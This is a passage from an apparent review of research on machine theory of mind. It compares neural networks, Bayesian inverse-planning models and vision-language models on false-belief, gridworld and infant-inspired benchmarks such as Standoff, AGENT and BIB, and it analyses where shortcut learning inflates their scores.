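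The network could instead have learned that distant objects have little influence on an actor's next step. The training episodes contain a lot of evidence about ignorance, since an actor that hasn't yet found its favourite object doesn't walk straight to it from across the maze but does react when the object is close. A network that learned this rule would also predict that distant swaps have little influence. That would be a useful generalisation from what actors don't know to what they wrongly believe, but it wouldn't require representing a belief. If the influence faded gradually with distance, the rule would also produce the soft boundary.

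The experiment can't rule this out because the actor's view depends only on distance, so anything out of sight in these mazes is also too far away. This is consistent with Aru and colleagues' objection about distances and positions. The network did learn more than one fixed distance, though. When it was trained on actors with windows from three to nine squares wide, it inferred from past behaviour how far each actor could see and adjusted its predictions. Adding a screen to block the actor's view of nearby objects would make it possible to test distance and sight separately, as it would with Aru and colleagues' dominant agent.

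Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet to predict what an actor believes. The training labels were the actors' own reports of where they thought each object was. ToMnet learned to predict reports of false beliefs as well as moves based on them. The researchers doubt that this method will scale in its current form, because outside a simulation nobody has such direct access to other people's beliefs.

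### Standoff

ToMnet's training nearly always covered the test. In *Standoff*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) removed parts of the training distribution to find out what a network would do without them. Their task copies competitive feeding, an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food. If the dominant animal hasn't seen where a piece of food is, the subordinate can safely take it.

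In Standoff, two treats of different sizes go into two of five boxes, and may then move between boxes. An opponent watches from the other side, but a wall sometimes blocks its view. The opponent goes to the largest treat it knows about and always arrives first. After watching five time steps, the network has to pick the box with the best treat that the opponent won't take. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

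If the opponent knows where the larger treat is, the network should choose the smaller one. If the opponent never saw the larger treat, or saw it only before it moved, the larger one is usually available. But an opponent with a false belief may go to a box that happens to contain the larger treat, so to succeed every time, the network has to predict which box the opponent will pick.

The opponent's belief about each treat can be true, false or absent, which gives nine combinations. Each combination occurs with and without an opponent, making 18 types of situation and 47,040 different trials. When there is no opponent, the label describes what one would have believed. Michelson and colleagues trained a small network with a recurrent memory, and no components designed for modelling minds, on different selections of these 18 types.

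| Training set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Full, opponent absent | All nine belief types, nobody competing |
| Full, opponent present | All nine belief types, with an opponent |
| Full, both | All 18 types |
| Single (18 versions) | One type only |
| Contrast (nine versions) | All nine types without an opponent, plus one type with an opponent |
| Homogeneous | The three types in which the opponent's beliefs about both treats are alike, with and without an opponent |

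Every network reached at least 97% accuracy on the types it had trained on. On other types, accuracy was high where the treat size that had been correct in training was still correct, and low otherwise. The most telling case is the contrast set whose only opponents are fully informed, which resembles the experience animals get before the real test. A network can score perfectly in training on this set with the rule "take the larger treat if you are alone, and the smaller one if you aren't". Networks trained on it did poorly with opponents that had false beliefs or no beliefs, where that rule also fails.

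Michelson and colleagues conclude that the network tends to learn shallow patterns. This seems right, but little in the training set required it to learn anything else. The wall never affected the correct answer in trials without an opponent, and its opponents in training always knew everything relevant. A chimpanzee, by contrast, has years of experience of other animals failing to notice food before it enters the experiment. The result shows that this network has no built-in bias towards tracking what others see, but it leaves open whether a network can learn to do so.

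The score of 97% or more after full training doesn't show that the network tracks beliefs either. The researchers point out that a network trained on every type may succeed by memorising rules for each situation. Success on a type withheld from training would be better evidence. The hardest type to transfer to was the one in which the opponent doesn't know about the larger treat and is wrong about the smaller one. The opponent picks the best box by accident in 34.5% of those trials, compared with 20% or fewer for the other types, so rules about treat size are least reliable there.

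Narrow training can leave a network's answers in new situations undetermined. The researchers trained three copies of each network, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their examples. Across all the tests, the standard deviation between copies averaged 2.65 percentage points. Copies that had seen only fully informed opponents learned their training set almost perfectly, but the standard deviation between them rose to 24 points when the opponent was wrong about the smaller treat.

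The comparison with chimpanzees is less clear. In an experiment by Hare and colleagues, chimpanzees distinguished informed opponents from uninformed and misinformed ones when there was one treat, but not when there were two and the opponent knew about only one of them. Michelson and colleagues guessed that networks with a similar weakness would transfer better from mixed beliefs to matching ones than from matching to mixed. Instead, transfer from matching to mixed beliefs was better by 10.2 points on average. The standard deviation across pairs was 21.3 points, so the average is a poor guide to any particular pair.

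The networks in these experiments learned from labelled correct answers. The task may be even harder for agents that learn from rewards. In an earlier progress report in *Theory of Mind*, Michelson (2023) noted that standard reinforcement-learning methods could handle a preliminary navigation task in the same environment, but none performed consistently on the tasks that measure theory of mind.

### Learning about others from first-person experience

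When a single network fails on Standoff, the failure alone doesn't show whether it misread the scene, lost track of the treats, ignored the wall or mispredicted the opponent's choice. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda separated these steps in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*. They first wrote rules that solve every trial and divided them into modules. One chain of modules works out what the player sees, what it should believe and which box it should choose. A matching chain does the same for the opponent. They then replaced one module at a time with a small neural network and left the others as rules.

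The design follows simulation theory, the idea that people understand others by putting themselves in the other person's place and running their own thought processes. The only training signal is whether the player's final choice was correct, so no module gets direct feedback about what the opponent saw or believed.

The first training stage contained only trials without an opponent. The second added fully informed opponents, and the third added opponents that had never seen the larger treat or had seen neither treat. The final test covered all the remaining cases, including every false belief. For each setting, the researchers trained 20 networks and tested the three with the lowest validation loss, so the results reflect the better training runs.

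The module that locates treats from the player's own viewpoint transferred almost perfectly, even after training without an opponent. The module that works out when the opponent's view is blocked did worst. After training on the simpler stages, a player with this module was right in only 40–52% of the final test's trials. Some of the opponent's other modules did much better once training included uninformed opponents. When training included every type of trial, nearly every module produced a player that scored above 98%.

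A single linear layer is enough to detect whether the wall is up, because the module only has to pick out one feature of the scene at each of five time steps. The simpler stages probably provided too little training signal for the module to learn this. Without an opponent, the module's output has no effect on the correct choice, and with a fully informed opponent, an output of "the opponent saw everything" works well. The module that reads the player's own surroundings affects the outcome of every trial, so it gets a useful training signal from the beginning.

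A player's own experience wasn't always enough either. A player whose own-belief module was a neural network scored 88% on the final test, even though the treats had moved in the same ways during the first stage. Michelson and colleagues suggest that neural networks are hard to train in the middle of a chain of fixed rules. So the asymmetry between self and other is real in this setup, but the setup itself causes part of the difficulty.

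An obvious remedy is to use the same module for the player and the opponent. A network that has learned to turn its own observations into beliefs could then apply the same weights to the opponent's observations. The researchers compared separate modules with two kinds of shared module, one trained on both viewpoints and one trained only on the player's. Sharing did not improve the modules that locate treats or form beliefs, and it only marginally improved those that make decisions. No version consistently did well on the final test.

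Part of the reason is that the player always sees everything. It never misses a treat being moved, so its own belief module never learns to handle gaps in the observations, which it needs to do when modelling the opponent. Michelson and colleagues tried to create such gaps by hiding random time steps from the player, eventually half of them. This improved the prediction of treat locations but didn't reliably help elsewhere, and it sometimes interfered with learning the training trials.

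Sharing weights also assumes that the opponent's observations are known. A person who imagines standing behind a wall already knows that walls block sight for others too. These results aren't strong evidence against simulation theory as an account of people, because people have plenty of first-person experience of being wrong. The modules were also simple feed-forward networks, and the researchers think recurrent networks or transformers might generalise better over sequences of events.

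### From first-order to nested beliefs

Standoff removes types of belief from training, whereas *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (Wang and Wang, 2025) removes levels of nested belief. It uses written stories instead of a gridworld. Wang and Wang trained a language model called ToMNN from scratch on Sally-Anne stories and questions with one level of belief ("where does Anna think the ball is?"). They then tested it on questions with two levels ("where does Ben think Anna thinks the ball is?") and three. ToMNN was trained on no other text, so it couldn't have picked up nested beliefs from novels or psychology papers.

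The main model had about 370 million parameters and trained on 1.0 to 1.3 million examples in each of 12 settings. The settings differed in the number of people (four to six), containers (three or four) and "links". A link means that one person was still in the room when another left, and so knows what the other believes. ToMNN correctly answered nearly 100% of first-order questions, about 56% to 79% of second-order questions and about 38% to 69% of third-order questions. Wang and Wang compare these scores with chance levels of 33% for three containers and 25% for four, and conclude that the network generalised spontaneously to higher orders.

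The format of the stories makes this comparison overstate the network's ability. In the template, each person moves the object to a container immediately before leaving and never returns. For example, Anna moves the ball to the box and leaves, then Ben moves it to the basket and leaves. To answer a first-order question about Anna, the network only has to find the sentence where Anna moves the ball and copy the container. It can get a perfect training score by looking up names, without tracking who saw what.

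A network could also answer most second-order questions correctly by looking up names. Under Wang and Wang's rules, the answer to "where does Ben think Anna thinks the ball is?" is Anna's container if Ben saw her leave, and Ben's own otherwise. Because the two people's containers are sometimes the same, a network that picked between them at random would be right 67% of the time with three containers and 62.5% with four. Averaged over the six settings, ToMNN scored about 66% with three containers and about 66% with four.

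A network would do better with an even simpler rule, ignoring the second name and answering the first-order question it had trained on. Most pairs of people aren't linked in the required direction, so the answer is usually the container of whoever the question names first. The last column below gives the scores this rule would get if the questions pick pairs of people at random. All figures are for three containers.

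| People and links | ToMNN, second order | ToMNN, third order | Second order, using only the first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 79% | 69% | 78% |
| 5 and 7 | 70% | 64% | 77% |
| 5 and 8 | 62% | 50% | 73% |
| 6 and 7 | 66% | 64% | 84% |
| 6 and 8 | 62% | 57% | 82% |
| 6 and 9 | 56% | 46% | 80% |

ToMNN beats this rule only in the first row, and only by a percentage point. It can't have been following the rule consistently, or it would have scored higher. But a network could do better than ToMNN by ignoring half the question, so a score well above one in three isn't evidence of reasoning about nested beliefs. A fairer test would score only the questions in which Ben saw Anna leave and their containers differ, because the first-name rule gets all of those wrong.

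Wang and Wang also trained larger models, and at around a billion parameters both second- and third-order accuracy settled above 80%. This result is harder to dismiss, though the first-name rule reaches similar scores on second-order questions in some settings. Accuracy fell most between the first and second order and less between the second and third, which Wang and Wang compare with children, for whom second-order beliefs are a major step. A simpler explanation is that the network had trained only on first-order questions, and almost any network would probably show a large drop at the first step beyond its training.

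### Trait modules, memory modules and newer designs

Several groups have tried to improve ToMnet by changing its architecture. In *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) built Trait-ToM, which uses a summary of an actor's past to set the prediction network's weights, instead of feeding the summary in as an extra input. Each actor in effect gets its own prediction network. The team tested Trait-ToM on actors that search for a key and a door of their favourite colour. Some actors search at random, and others guess where the object is, go there to check, and guess again.

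Both observers were trained in two ways. In mixed training, every batch could contain any of the 32 types of actor. In sequential training, the observer was trained on one type for 30,000 steps, then on the next, without returning to earlier types. The observers had to classify whether the actor was currently trying to find, go to or pick up an object. The accuracies for actors that test their guesses were as follows.

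| Observer | Mixed training | Sequence 1 | Sequence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMnet | 75.9% | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| Trait-ToM | 82.1% | 56.5% | 54.6% |

Trait-ToM did better than ToMnet in every column, but whether training was mixed or sequential mattered much more than the architecture. Trait-ToM's score fell by more than 25 points when training switched from mixed to sequential, whereas its biggest advantage over ToMnet here was eight points. These scores reflect forgetting as well as transfer, since the observers had encountered all of the actor types at some point.

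To isolate transfer, Nguyen and colleagues measured each observer's average accuracy at predicting the intentions of actor types it hadn't reached yet. Trait-ToM scored higher on this measure too, but so would any observer that is more accurate in general. The observers also took a false-belief test with swapped objects, after training that included swaps. Both observers' predictions correlated strongly with the actors' real changes in behaviour. When the actor had the narrowest view, the correlation was 0.929 for ToMnet and 0.936 for Trait-ToM, a statistically significant but tiny improvement.

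The same group then built ToMMY, an observer with an explicit memory (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023, *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network*). ToMnet compresses everything it has seen of an actor's past into one short summary, which makes details from long ago hard to recover. ToMMY instead stores individual moments and retrieves the ones that seem relevant. The actors move through a series of rooms, and the observer can see only the room the actor is in. The researchers trained the observers on episodes with three rooms and tested them on episodes with three or five rooms. The extra rooms contained distracting objects.

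ToMMY predicted the actor's preferred colour better than ToMnet did in both tests. Because it was already ahead with three rooms, its lead with five isn't clear evidence of better transfer and may just reflect better memory. ToMMY also did better in a false-belief task in which the observer had to recall where some keys had been several rooms earlier. An observer that has forgotten the keys' old position can't tell that the actor's belief about them is out of date. Longer episodes with familiar kinds of actor are still a fairly mild shift, though. Only the versions whose training examples had been rebalanced towards rare actions learned to predict when an actor would pick something up, so that improvement came from the training data rather than the architecture.

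Newer work has mostly moved to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game on a grid, where an observer has to work with partners it doesn't know. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a ToMnet-style network to predict a partner's next intention, such as picking up an onion. The network chooses from a list of intentions that the designers wrote for that environment, and it trains on correct labels from the game. This makes its predictions easy to use, but the network can't predict an intention that isn't on the list, which is also a limitation of hand-written planners.

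*ToM2Vec* (2026) includes a false-belief test in a purpose-built kitchen layout with eight cupboards, whose contents are invisible until somebody opens them. An observer watches two players, one of whom leaves and can no longer see what happens. ToM2Vec did best of the methods compared on this test. It also updated its predictions sensibly as evidence came in, assigning a higher probability to plans involving dishes and a lower one to plans involving onions when a partner kept moving towards the dishes. Cupboards improve on ToMnet's swaps in one respect, because a player can stand right beside one without knowing what it contains.

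*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) offers the most direct recent comparison of observers in new environments. It describes a different kind of observer, ROTE, which represents an actor's behaviour as a short computer program. In a gridworld where actors carry coloured blocks around obstacles, ROTE needed no further training to transfer to new environments, and did so better than the other methods, which included a recurrent network modelled on ToMnet. A program such as "carry the blue blocks to the corner" still applies when the walls move, whereas a network's learned link between images and actions may no longer hold. Some of the actors were scripted programs, which suits an observer that looks for programs, but the researchers also tested ROTE on people's behaviour in the same gridworld.

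## Neural and Bayesian models on held-out scenarios

Most of the gridworld experiments compared networks with other networks, so they don't show whether a planner would have handled the same change of situation better. Researchers have tested both kinds of observer on two benchmarks, AGENT and BIB. Both benchmarks take their scenes from infant research and score an observer on pairs of clips, one plausible and one implausible.

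### Four scenarios from infant research

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) contains 3,360 trials across four scenarios, made from short 3D animations. In these, an actor (a sphere, cone or cube) moves past obstacles such as walls, ramps and gaps in the floor to reach an object. Each trial has one or more familiarisation clips of an actor, then a test clip of the same actor, usually in a changed scene.

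- Goal preferences. The actor goes to one of two objects, which swap places in half of the test clips. The actor should go to the same object again.
- Action efficiency. The actor makes a detour to get past an obstacle. At test the obstacle is often gone, smaller or out of the way, and the actor should take the shortest path now open to it.
- Unobserved constraints. The actor jumps or swerves behind a screen. When the screen falls, it should reveal an obstacle that made the detour necessary.
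- Cost-reward trade-offs. The actor will cross a medium-sized obstacle for one object but only an easy one for another. When both objects are present, it should choose the one it worked harder for.

The scenarios divide into 13 types of trial, which vary the scene so that simple rules fail on some of them. In one type, the implausible clip shows the actor passing straight through a wall, so an observer that expects only straight-line movement would wrongly judge it plausible.

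Shu and colleagues asked 300 adults to rate clips from 240 of the test trials for surprise, with ten people per trial. In every pair, the implausible clip had the higher average rating. When individual ratings were compared, after adjusting for how each person used the scale, the implausible clip was rated higher 91% of the time.

### How BIPaCK and ToMnet-G predict a path

BIPaCK, short for Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge, rebuilds each scene in a physics engine, with blocks for obstacles and spheres for everything else. It tries many settings for the physics (gravity, friction, density) and for the actor (how much it values each object and how much it minds exerting force). For each combination, a planner finds the path that best balances reward against effort. Combinations that reproduce the paths in the training clips gain probability, and the familiarisation clips then adjust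 these probabilities for the particular actor. BIPaCK measures surprise at a test clip as the average distance between its predicted paths and the actor's real one.

ToMnet-G is a version of ToMnet for these scenes. Its input is a graph with a node for the actor and for each object and obstacle. Each node has a category, a colour and a bounding box. Like ToMnet, it turns the familiarisation clips into a character embedding and combines this with the start of the test scene. It outputs a whole path, and its surprise is the distance between that path and the real one. It has no planner or physics engine, so it can learn how actors get past walls only from the 1,920 training trials, all of which end plausibly.

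In the main experiments, both observers received the correct position and size of everything in the scene, so differences in vision can't explain their scores. BIPaCK had a physics engine, a planner and the assumption that goals are objects. However, a different physics engine produced the animations, and the animated actors followed scripted waypoints instead of BIPaCK's planner.

For the unobserved-constraints scenario, the researchers removed the screen, filled in the hidden part of the path with a fitted curve, and measured how surprising the completed path was. Neither observer therefore had to infer a hidden obstacle, which makes the scenario closer to a second efficiency test than to the infant experiment it was based on.

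### Leaving out a type or a whole scenario

The table gives the proportion of pairs that each observer ordered correctly, with chance at .50.

| Observer and training | Goal preferences | Action efficiency | Unobserved constraints | Cost-reward | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adult | .95 | .91 | .92 | .87 | .91 |
| BIPaCK, everything | .99 | .97 | .90 | .95 | .96 |
| BIPaCK, one type left out | .98 | .97 | .86 | .94 | .94 |
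| BIPaCK, one scenario left out | .98 | .95 | .87 | .92 | .94 |
| ToMnet-G, everything | .84 | .98 | .89 | .89 | .90 |
| ToMnet-G, one type left out | .75 | .66 | .69 | .48 | .65 |
| ToMnet-G, one scenario left out | .71 | .65 | .73 | .75 | .71 |

With full training, the network almost matched a single adult, but its score fell by about 20 points or more on scenarios outside its training distribution, compared with two points for BIPaCK.

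ToMnet-G did worse with one type missing than with a whole scenario missing because of how the researchers divided the data. To leave out a type, they trained a separate network on only the remaining types in that scenario, so its training also excluded the other three scenarios. In the cost-reward scenario, which has only two types, ToMnet-G scored .48 on the second type after training on only the first, and .95 after training on the other three scenarios. The fall from .90 to .65 therefore reflects narrower training as well as an unfamiliar type.

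ToMnet-G scored lowest, at .05, on the trials where an actor passes through a wall, meaning that in 19 out of 20 pairs its error was larger when the actor did not pass through the wall. It had trained on the other four efficiency types. In most test clips of those types, the obstacle has gone, lies off the path or has a door or bridge, so the right prediction is a straighter path than before. A network can fit most of those clips by always predicting a straight line, and ToMnet-G probably learned to do this.

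After training on the other three scenarios instead, the network scored .85 on the wall trials but only .35 on the simplest efficiency type, where the obstacle disappears and the actor should stop making the detour. It often predicted the detour anyway. The network with efficiency training had scored .90 on this type, but it predicted paths through walls. A planner avoids both mistakes because it calculates the path from the obstacles in the scene.

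Full training didn't get rid of shortcuts either. In all four preference types, the actor should go to the object it chose before. ToMnet-G was perfect on types 1.2 and 1.4, where the other object is also harder to reach at test. On the other two, where both objects are equally easy to reach, it scored only .57 and .67, little better than guessing. Shu and colleagues conclude that the network learned to predict movement away from the difficult obstacle. Its overall score of .90 is therefore misleading, because it hadn't properly learned preferences even in situations it had trained on.

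BIPaCK was weakest on type 2.3, in which a smaller wall replaces a larger one. It scored .85 with full training, .80 with the type left out and .75 with the scenario left out. The actor jumps over the small wall, but BIPaCK sometimes predicted that it would walk around, because the training clips had led it to misjudge how much effort jumping takes. The familiarisation clips improved this estimate, and without them accuracy would have dropped by a further 10–15%. A Bayesian model with parameters fitted to data can also suffer from distribution shift, although here the shift affected only one parameter.

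Shu and colleagues also compared the models' accuracy with people's on each of the 13 types. Across types, BIPaCK's accuracy correlated with human accuracy at .55, and ToMnet-G's at .06. BIPaCK's correlation is only weak evidence that it generalises as people do, because it depends heavily on two types that were difficult for both BIPaCK and people, the small wall and the simpler cost-reward trials. Across the other 11 types, the correlation is only about .1. BIPaCK has a perfect score on eight of the 13 types, so its accuracy varies too little for the correlation to show much.

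### BIB's training tasks and HBToM

Gandhi and colleagues consider the differences between training and test in AGENT relatively minor. BIB has one fixed split between training and test, which requires an observer to combine things it learned separately.

| Background training task | Episodes | What changes at test |
|---|---|---|
| One object at varied places in the grid | 10,000 | A second object appears, or the barriers change |
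| Two objects right beside the actor | 10,000 | The objects are further away |
| One object, with a new actor taking over partway through | 4,000 | There are two objects, and the new actor arrives only in the test clip |
| An actor shut in by a green barrier, which it opens with a key | 4,000 | The barrier surrounds the object, blocks nothing or is absent |

Some tests require more than recombining what appeared in training. The irrational-actor test, for example, includes an irrational actor, and none appears in the training episodes. During familiarisation, one actor takes curved paths around a barrier, while the irrational actor takes the same paths with nothing in the way. At test, both take a wasteful path. This should be surprising only from the first actor, since the second has always behaved like that.

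Gandhi and colleagues checked that their three networks had learned the training tasks, but the networks failed the preference test. They scored 48–50% on the multi-agent test, which checks whether an observer keeps one actor's preferences separate from another's, and 50–74% on the test with an irrational actor. In the tests with a key, a single score can be misleading. All three networks scored about 99% when the green barrier was absent, because they expected the actor to head straight for the object, but only 47–63% when the barrier blocked the way and the actor needed the key.

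HBToM, the hierarchical Bayesian model from Tan and colleagues, scored 99.7% on preference, 99.2% on the multi-agent test and 96.6% on the irrational actor. It is hierarchical because it infers an actor's lasting traits as well as its goal in a single clip. It has one prior over the actor's preferences and another over how efficiently the actor moves.

The preference prior is flat, so two objects start out equally likely. If the actor goes to the ball in all eight familiarisation clips, the probability that it goes there next rises to (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.9. HBToM measures surprise partly by how far these probabilities move during the test clip. They move by about 0.1 if the actor goes to the ball and by about 0.9 if it goes to the bear. HBToM does well on the multi-agent test because it gives a new actor its own prior, so the probabilities begin at 0.5 and move by the same amount whichever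 object the new actor chooses.

The efficiency prior works similarly, with five possible values of β from 0.2 to 0.8. In the corridor example, a step in the wrong direction lengthened the path by two. An actor takes that step with probability 0.17 if β is 0.8 and 0.40 if β is 0.2, so ten wrong steps favour the lower value by about 6,000 to 1. After eight wasteful clips, HBToM's estimate of β is already low, so another wasteful clip changes it little, whereas a wasteful clip after eight efficient ones changes it a lot.

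### A video transformer and a graph network

Later networks closed some of the gap, but each on different tests. Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, trained a video transformer, a network that uses attention to relate parts of different frames. It learns from pixels and predicts the next frame and the actor's next position. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, built IRENE, which takes graphs instead of pixels. They made the graphs from BIB's data files, with a node for each entity and links for spatial relations such as "adjacent" or "aligned". A transformer then summarises the familiarisation clips.

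All network scores below measure surprise as the largest prediction error in a clip. The first column gives the range for the three original networks.

| BIB test | Original networks | Video transformer | IRENE | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26–48% | 80.8% | 48.5% | 99.7% |
| Multi-agent | 48–50% | 49.2% | 74.9% | 99.2% |
| Inaccessible goal | 74–82% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 99.7% |
| Efficient path (path control) | 93–99% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 94.9% |
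| Irrational actor | 50–74% | 34.1% | 85.7% | 96.6% |
| Key, barrier absent | 99–100% | 97.9% | 78.4% | 98.8% |
| Key, barrier irrelevant | 55–78% | 91.9% | 52.4% | 97.0% |
| Key, barrier blocking | 47–63% | 64.2% | 83.5% | 99.7% |

The video transformer was the first of these networks to do well on preferences. To find out what it relied on, Hein and Diepold removed small patches of the familiarisation clips one at a time and measured the effect. In about half of cases, the most important patch came from the last two frames, when the actor had reached its object. The network also did almost as well with one familiarisation clip as with eight. It seems to have learned to infer the preference from which object the actor ended up beside, which is reasonable when actors' preferences never change.

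The transformer's scores on the tests with a key are less convincing. It scored 92.6% across them when measured by average error instead of largest error, but its predicted frames show that it hadn't learned how the lock works. It usually predicted that the key would vanish at the first step, although the actor hadn't picked it up. In 47% of cases, it gave some probability to the actor moving to the key's position at the first step, even though the key was usually far away. It also often predicted that the barrier would disappear near the end without anyone opening it. These predictions would have been correct in the training episodes, where the key always lies beside the actor and the barrier is always gone by the time the actor reaches its goal.

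The transformer scored 34.1% on the irrational actor, which means its error was usually larger for the actor that had always been wasteful. Its early layers responded differently to the two actors, but the difference had almost vanished by the later layers. Hein and Diepold think the remaining error came from the unfamiliar behaviour itself. They also point out that infants expected both actors to be efficient, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model differs from infants.

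IRENE scored better than the transformer on the multi-agent and irrational-actor tests but had none of its success on preferences. Bortoletto and colleagues retrained IRENE on each of the 14 smaller combinations of the four training tasks. Its preference score changed by at most two points, and was still at chance with training on the preference task alone.

Omitting some training episodes improved IRENE's average on the key tests. It rose from 71.5% to 80.4% when the episodes with a key were left out, and by almost 16 points when IRENE was trained only on episodes with a single object. A network that has never learned about removable barriers ignores them and predicts a direct path to the object, which is correct in two of the three key tests. More relevant training made the network respond to the barrier, but it did not always distinguish cases where the barrier mattered from cases where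 it didn't.

A further experiment makes IRENE's better scores hard to interpret. When IRENE kept only the links between adjacent entities, its scores rose to 98.2% on the multi-agent test and 99.7% on the irrational actor, but fell to 31.7% and 37.6% on the two tests of efficient movement, which nearly every other network solves. A model that understood efficiency well enough to recognise an irrational actor should also recognise an efficient path. The near-perfect scores probably come from a feature of the clips that has little to do with rationality, although the researchers did not identify one.

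### Better inference or more information

HBToM and BIPaCK were built with a lot of knowledge that the networks had to learn. In some of BIB's tests, this knowledge accounts for much of the Bayesian models' scores. Tan and colleagues programmed HBToM with the knowledge that a key opens a lock and that the barrier then disappears. They also added a rule that removes unreachable objects from the actor's list of possible goals. The rule is sensible, but the inaccessible-goal test requires little else, so HBToM's 99.7% there mainly confirms that the researchers wrote the rule correctly.

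HBToM also reads the exact state of each scene from BIB's data files, but clean input seems to matter less than built-in assumptions, since Tan and colleagues report similar performance from a version that worked from 3D observations. Among the networks, IRENE had object-level input and remained at chance on preferences, while the video transformer reached about 81% from pixels. These two networks differ in many other ways, so their scores don't show that pixels are better, only that object-level input isn't enough for a network to generalise. ToMnet-G also had object-level input and still had trouble with new situations.

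Bortoletto and colleagues decline to compare IRENE with HBToM. They object to HBToM's strong assumptions and to the last stage of its scoring, in which classifiers turn three measures of surprise into one plausibility rating. Tan and colleagues tuned two of the classifiers on 220 synthetic episodes similar to the BIB tests and set the third by hand. They couldn't use BIB's own training episodes because those contain no implausible behaviour. The networks were trained without any examples of such behaviour, so the tuning gave HBToM an extra advantage.

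However, the tuning can't explain much of the gap on preferences. Each classifier turns a larger surprise into a lower plausibility, whatever its exact weights. HBToM's goal probabilities shift much more when the actor goes to the wrong object, so almost any sensible weights would rank the pair correctly. Tuning could matter more on the efficiency tests, where the measures of surprise may disagree.

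HBToM's more important advantage on preferences is that its list of possible goals excludes places, as in the ball-and-bear case. It still has to infer which object the actor prefers, keep a separate record for each actor and detect when an actor is habitually inefficient. The multi-agent and irrational-actor tests depend more on these abilities, so they are better evidence of how well HBToM infers. Even in those tests, the researchers had chosen preference and efficiency in advance as the traits to track.

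Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, show how much difference a simple label can make. Their version of Woodward's task used icons, and the networks had to predict whether an actor would go left or right. People, animals and hands followed the object they had approached before, while inanimate actors such as books returned to the same place. One version of the network also received an arbitrary label marking each actor as animate or not, and had to learn what the label implied.

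With 320 training examples, the labelled version reached 100% on new objects and the unlabelled version about 80%. In a longer version of the task, both networks trained first on one set of actors and then on a task with new actors. The labelled version again reached 100%, while the unlabelled one reached 65%. When the researchers flipped the layout and kept the same actors, the labelled version scored nearly 100% and the unlabelled one 68%. The label corresponds exactly to the rule that generated the data, so its benefit is unsurprising. The two networks differed by only one word per actor, but someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that only the labelled one reasoned about actors.

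In a further experiment, a network learned to assign the label itself, based on whether the actor moved on its own in two extra frames. It needed only 320 examples. A network that received the same frames without the intermediate step reached about 60%, then 74% and 85% as its training set grew. This suggests that part of the advantage comes from splitting the problem into steps, although a researcher still had to choose the concept and supply the correct labels for the first step.

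These experiments suggest that much of the gap between Bayesian models and networks comes from differences in the information they are given, mostly about what can be a goal and how the world works. Shu and colleagues accept that BIPaCK needs an accurate 3D scene and a built-in model of physics, which it won't always have in the real world. None of these experiments gives a network HBToM's planner, or adds "the left side" to HBToM's list of goals, so we don't know exactly how much each difference contributes.

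Two newer lines of work try to obtain this information without writing it by hand. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) describes LIRAS, which uses a verbal description of an actor and its surroundings, along with video frames, to generate a model of the environment and a rational planner for each task. It then applies Bayesian inverse planning. For physics, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that a network called V-JEPA learned regularities such as the persistence of hidden objects by predicting its own learned features, instead of pixels, for masked parts of ordinary videos. The tests involved objects and not actors, so V-JEPA may be learning something like BIPaCK's physics engine, but there is no evidence that it learns the planner.

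### Vision-language models and newer video tests

Large models that take images or video as well as text have had far broader training than the networks above, and researchers have mostly tested them on new sets of scenes. Researchers have used AGENT little. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to test IRENE on it but could not reproduce the original models from the published description, and in 2024 they knew of no other paper that reported AGENT results.

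In the most direct recent comparison, Treger and Ullman gave eight vision-language models and 200 adults a video version of the object swap. In half of the videos, a person or animal approaches one of two objects. In the rest, a pendulum pushes something inanimate, such as a ball, towards one of them. The objects then swap places, and the observer chooses between two pictures of what happens next. The correct picture shows a living actor going to the same object as before, or an inanimate one going to the same place.

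The table shows how often each observer predicted the same object, calculated from the accuracy Treger and Ullman report in each condition. These rates distinguish an ability to tell the two kinds of actor apart from a general preference for one answer.

| Observer | Same object, living actor | Same object, inanimate actor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 19% | 56 points |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% | 73 points |
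| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% | 53 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% | 42 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% | 31 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 points |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% | −3 points |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | −5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% | −12 points |

The four models in the lower half show no reliable sign of treating the two kinds of actor differently, since a difference of 12 points could easily arise by chance with 100 videos per condition. The four stronger models, which were recent in early 2026, all treat them differently. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted the same object six times as often for living actors as for inanimate ones, so it was sensitive to the distinction. It was right about living actors only 37% of the time, which looks worse than guessing, because it had a strong general tendency to predict the same place. In sensitivity to the distinction,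 Gemini 3.1 Pro was close to the adults and Qwen 3.5 Plus exceeded them.

It is unclear which cues in the videos the stronger models used. Only the inanimate actors appear beside a pendulum, so a model could separate the conditions by looking for the pendulum. The models' training text also very probably includes descriptions of Woodward's famous experiment and its result. Videos of a living actor without an obvious goal, or an inanimate one that moves without a visible push, would be a harder test.

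Failures can be ambiguous too, because a model may simply lose track of which object is which. *BabyVision* (2026) tests basic visual skills, including visual tracking and spatial perception, with 388 questions that rely as little as possible on language. It found a substantial gap between current multimodal models and people. A wrong answer after a swap is therefore weak evidence about theory of mind unless the model can also report where each object went. The Sally-Anne test included control questions to check this.

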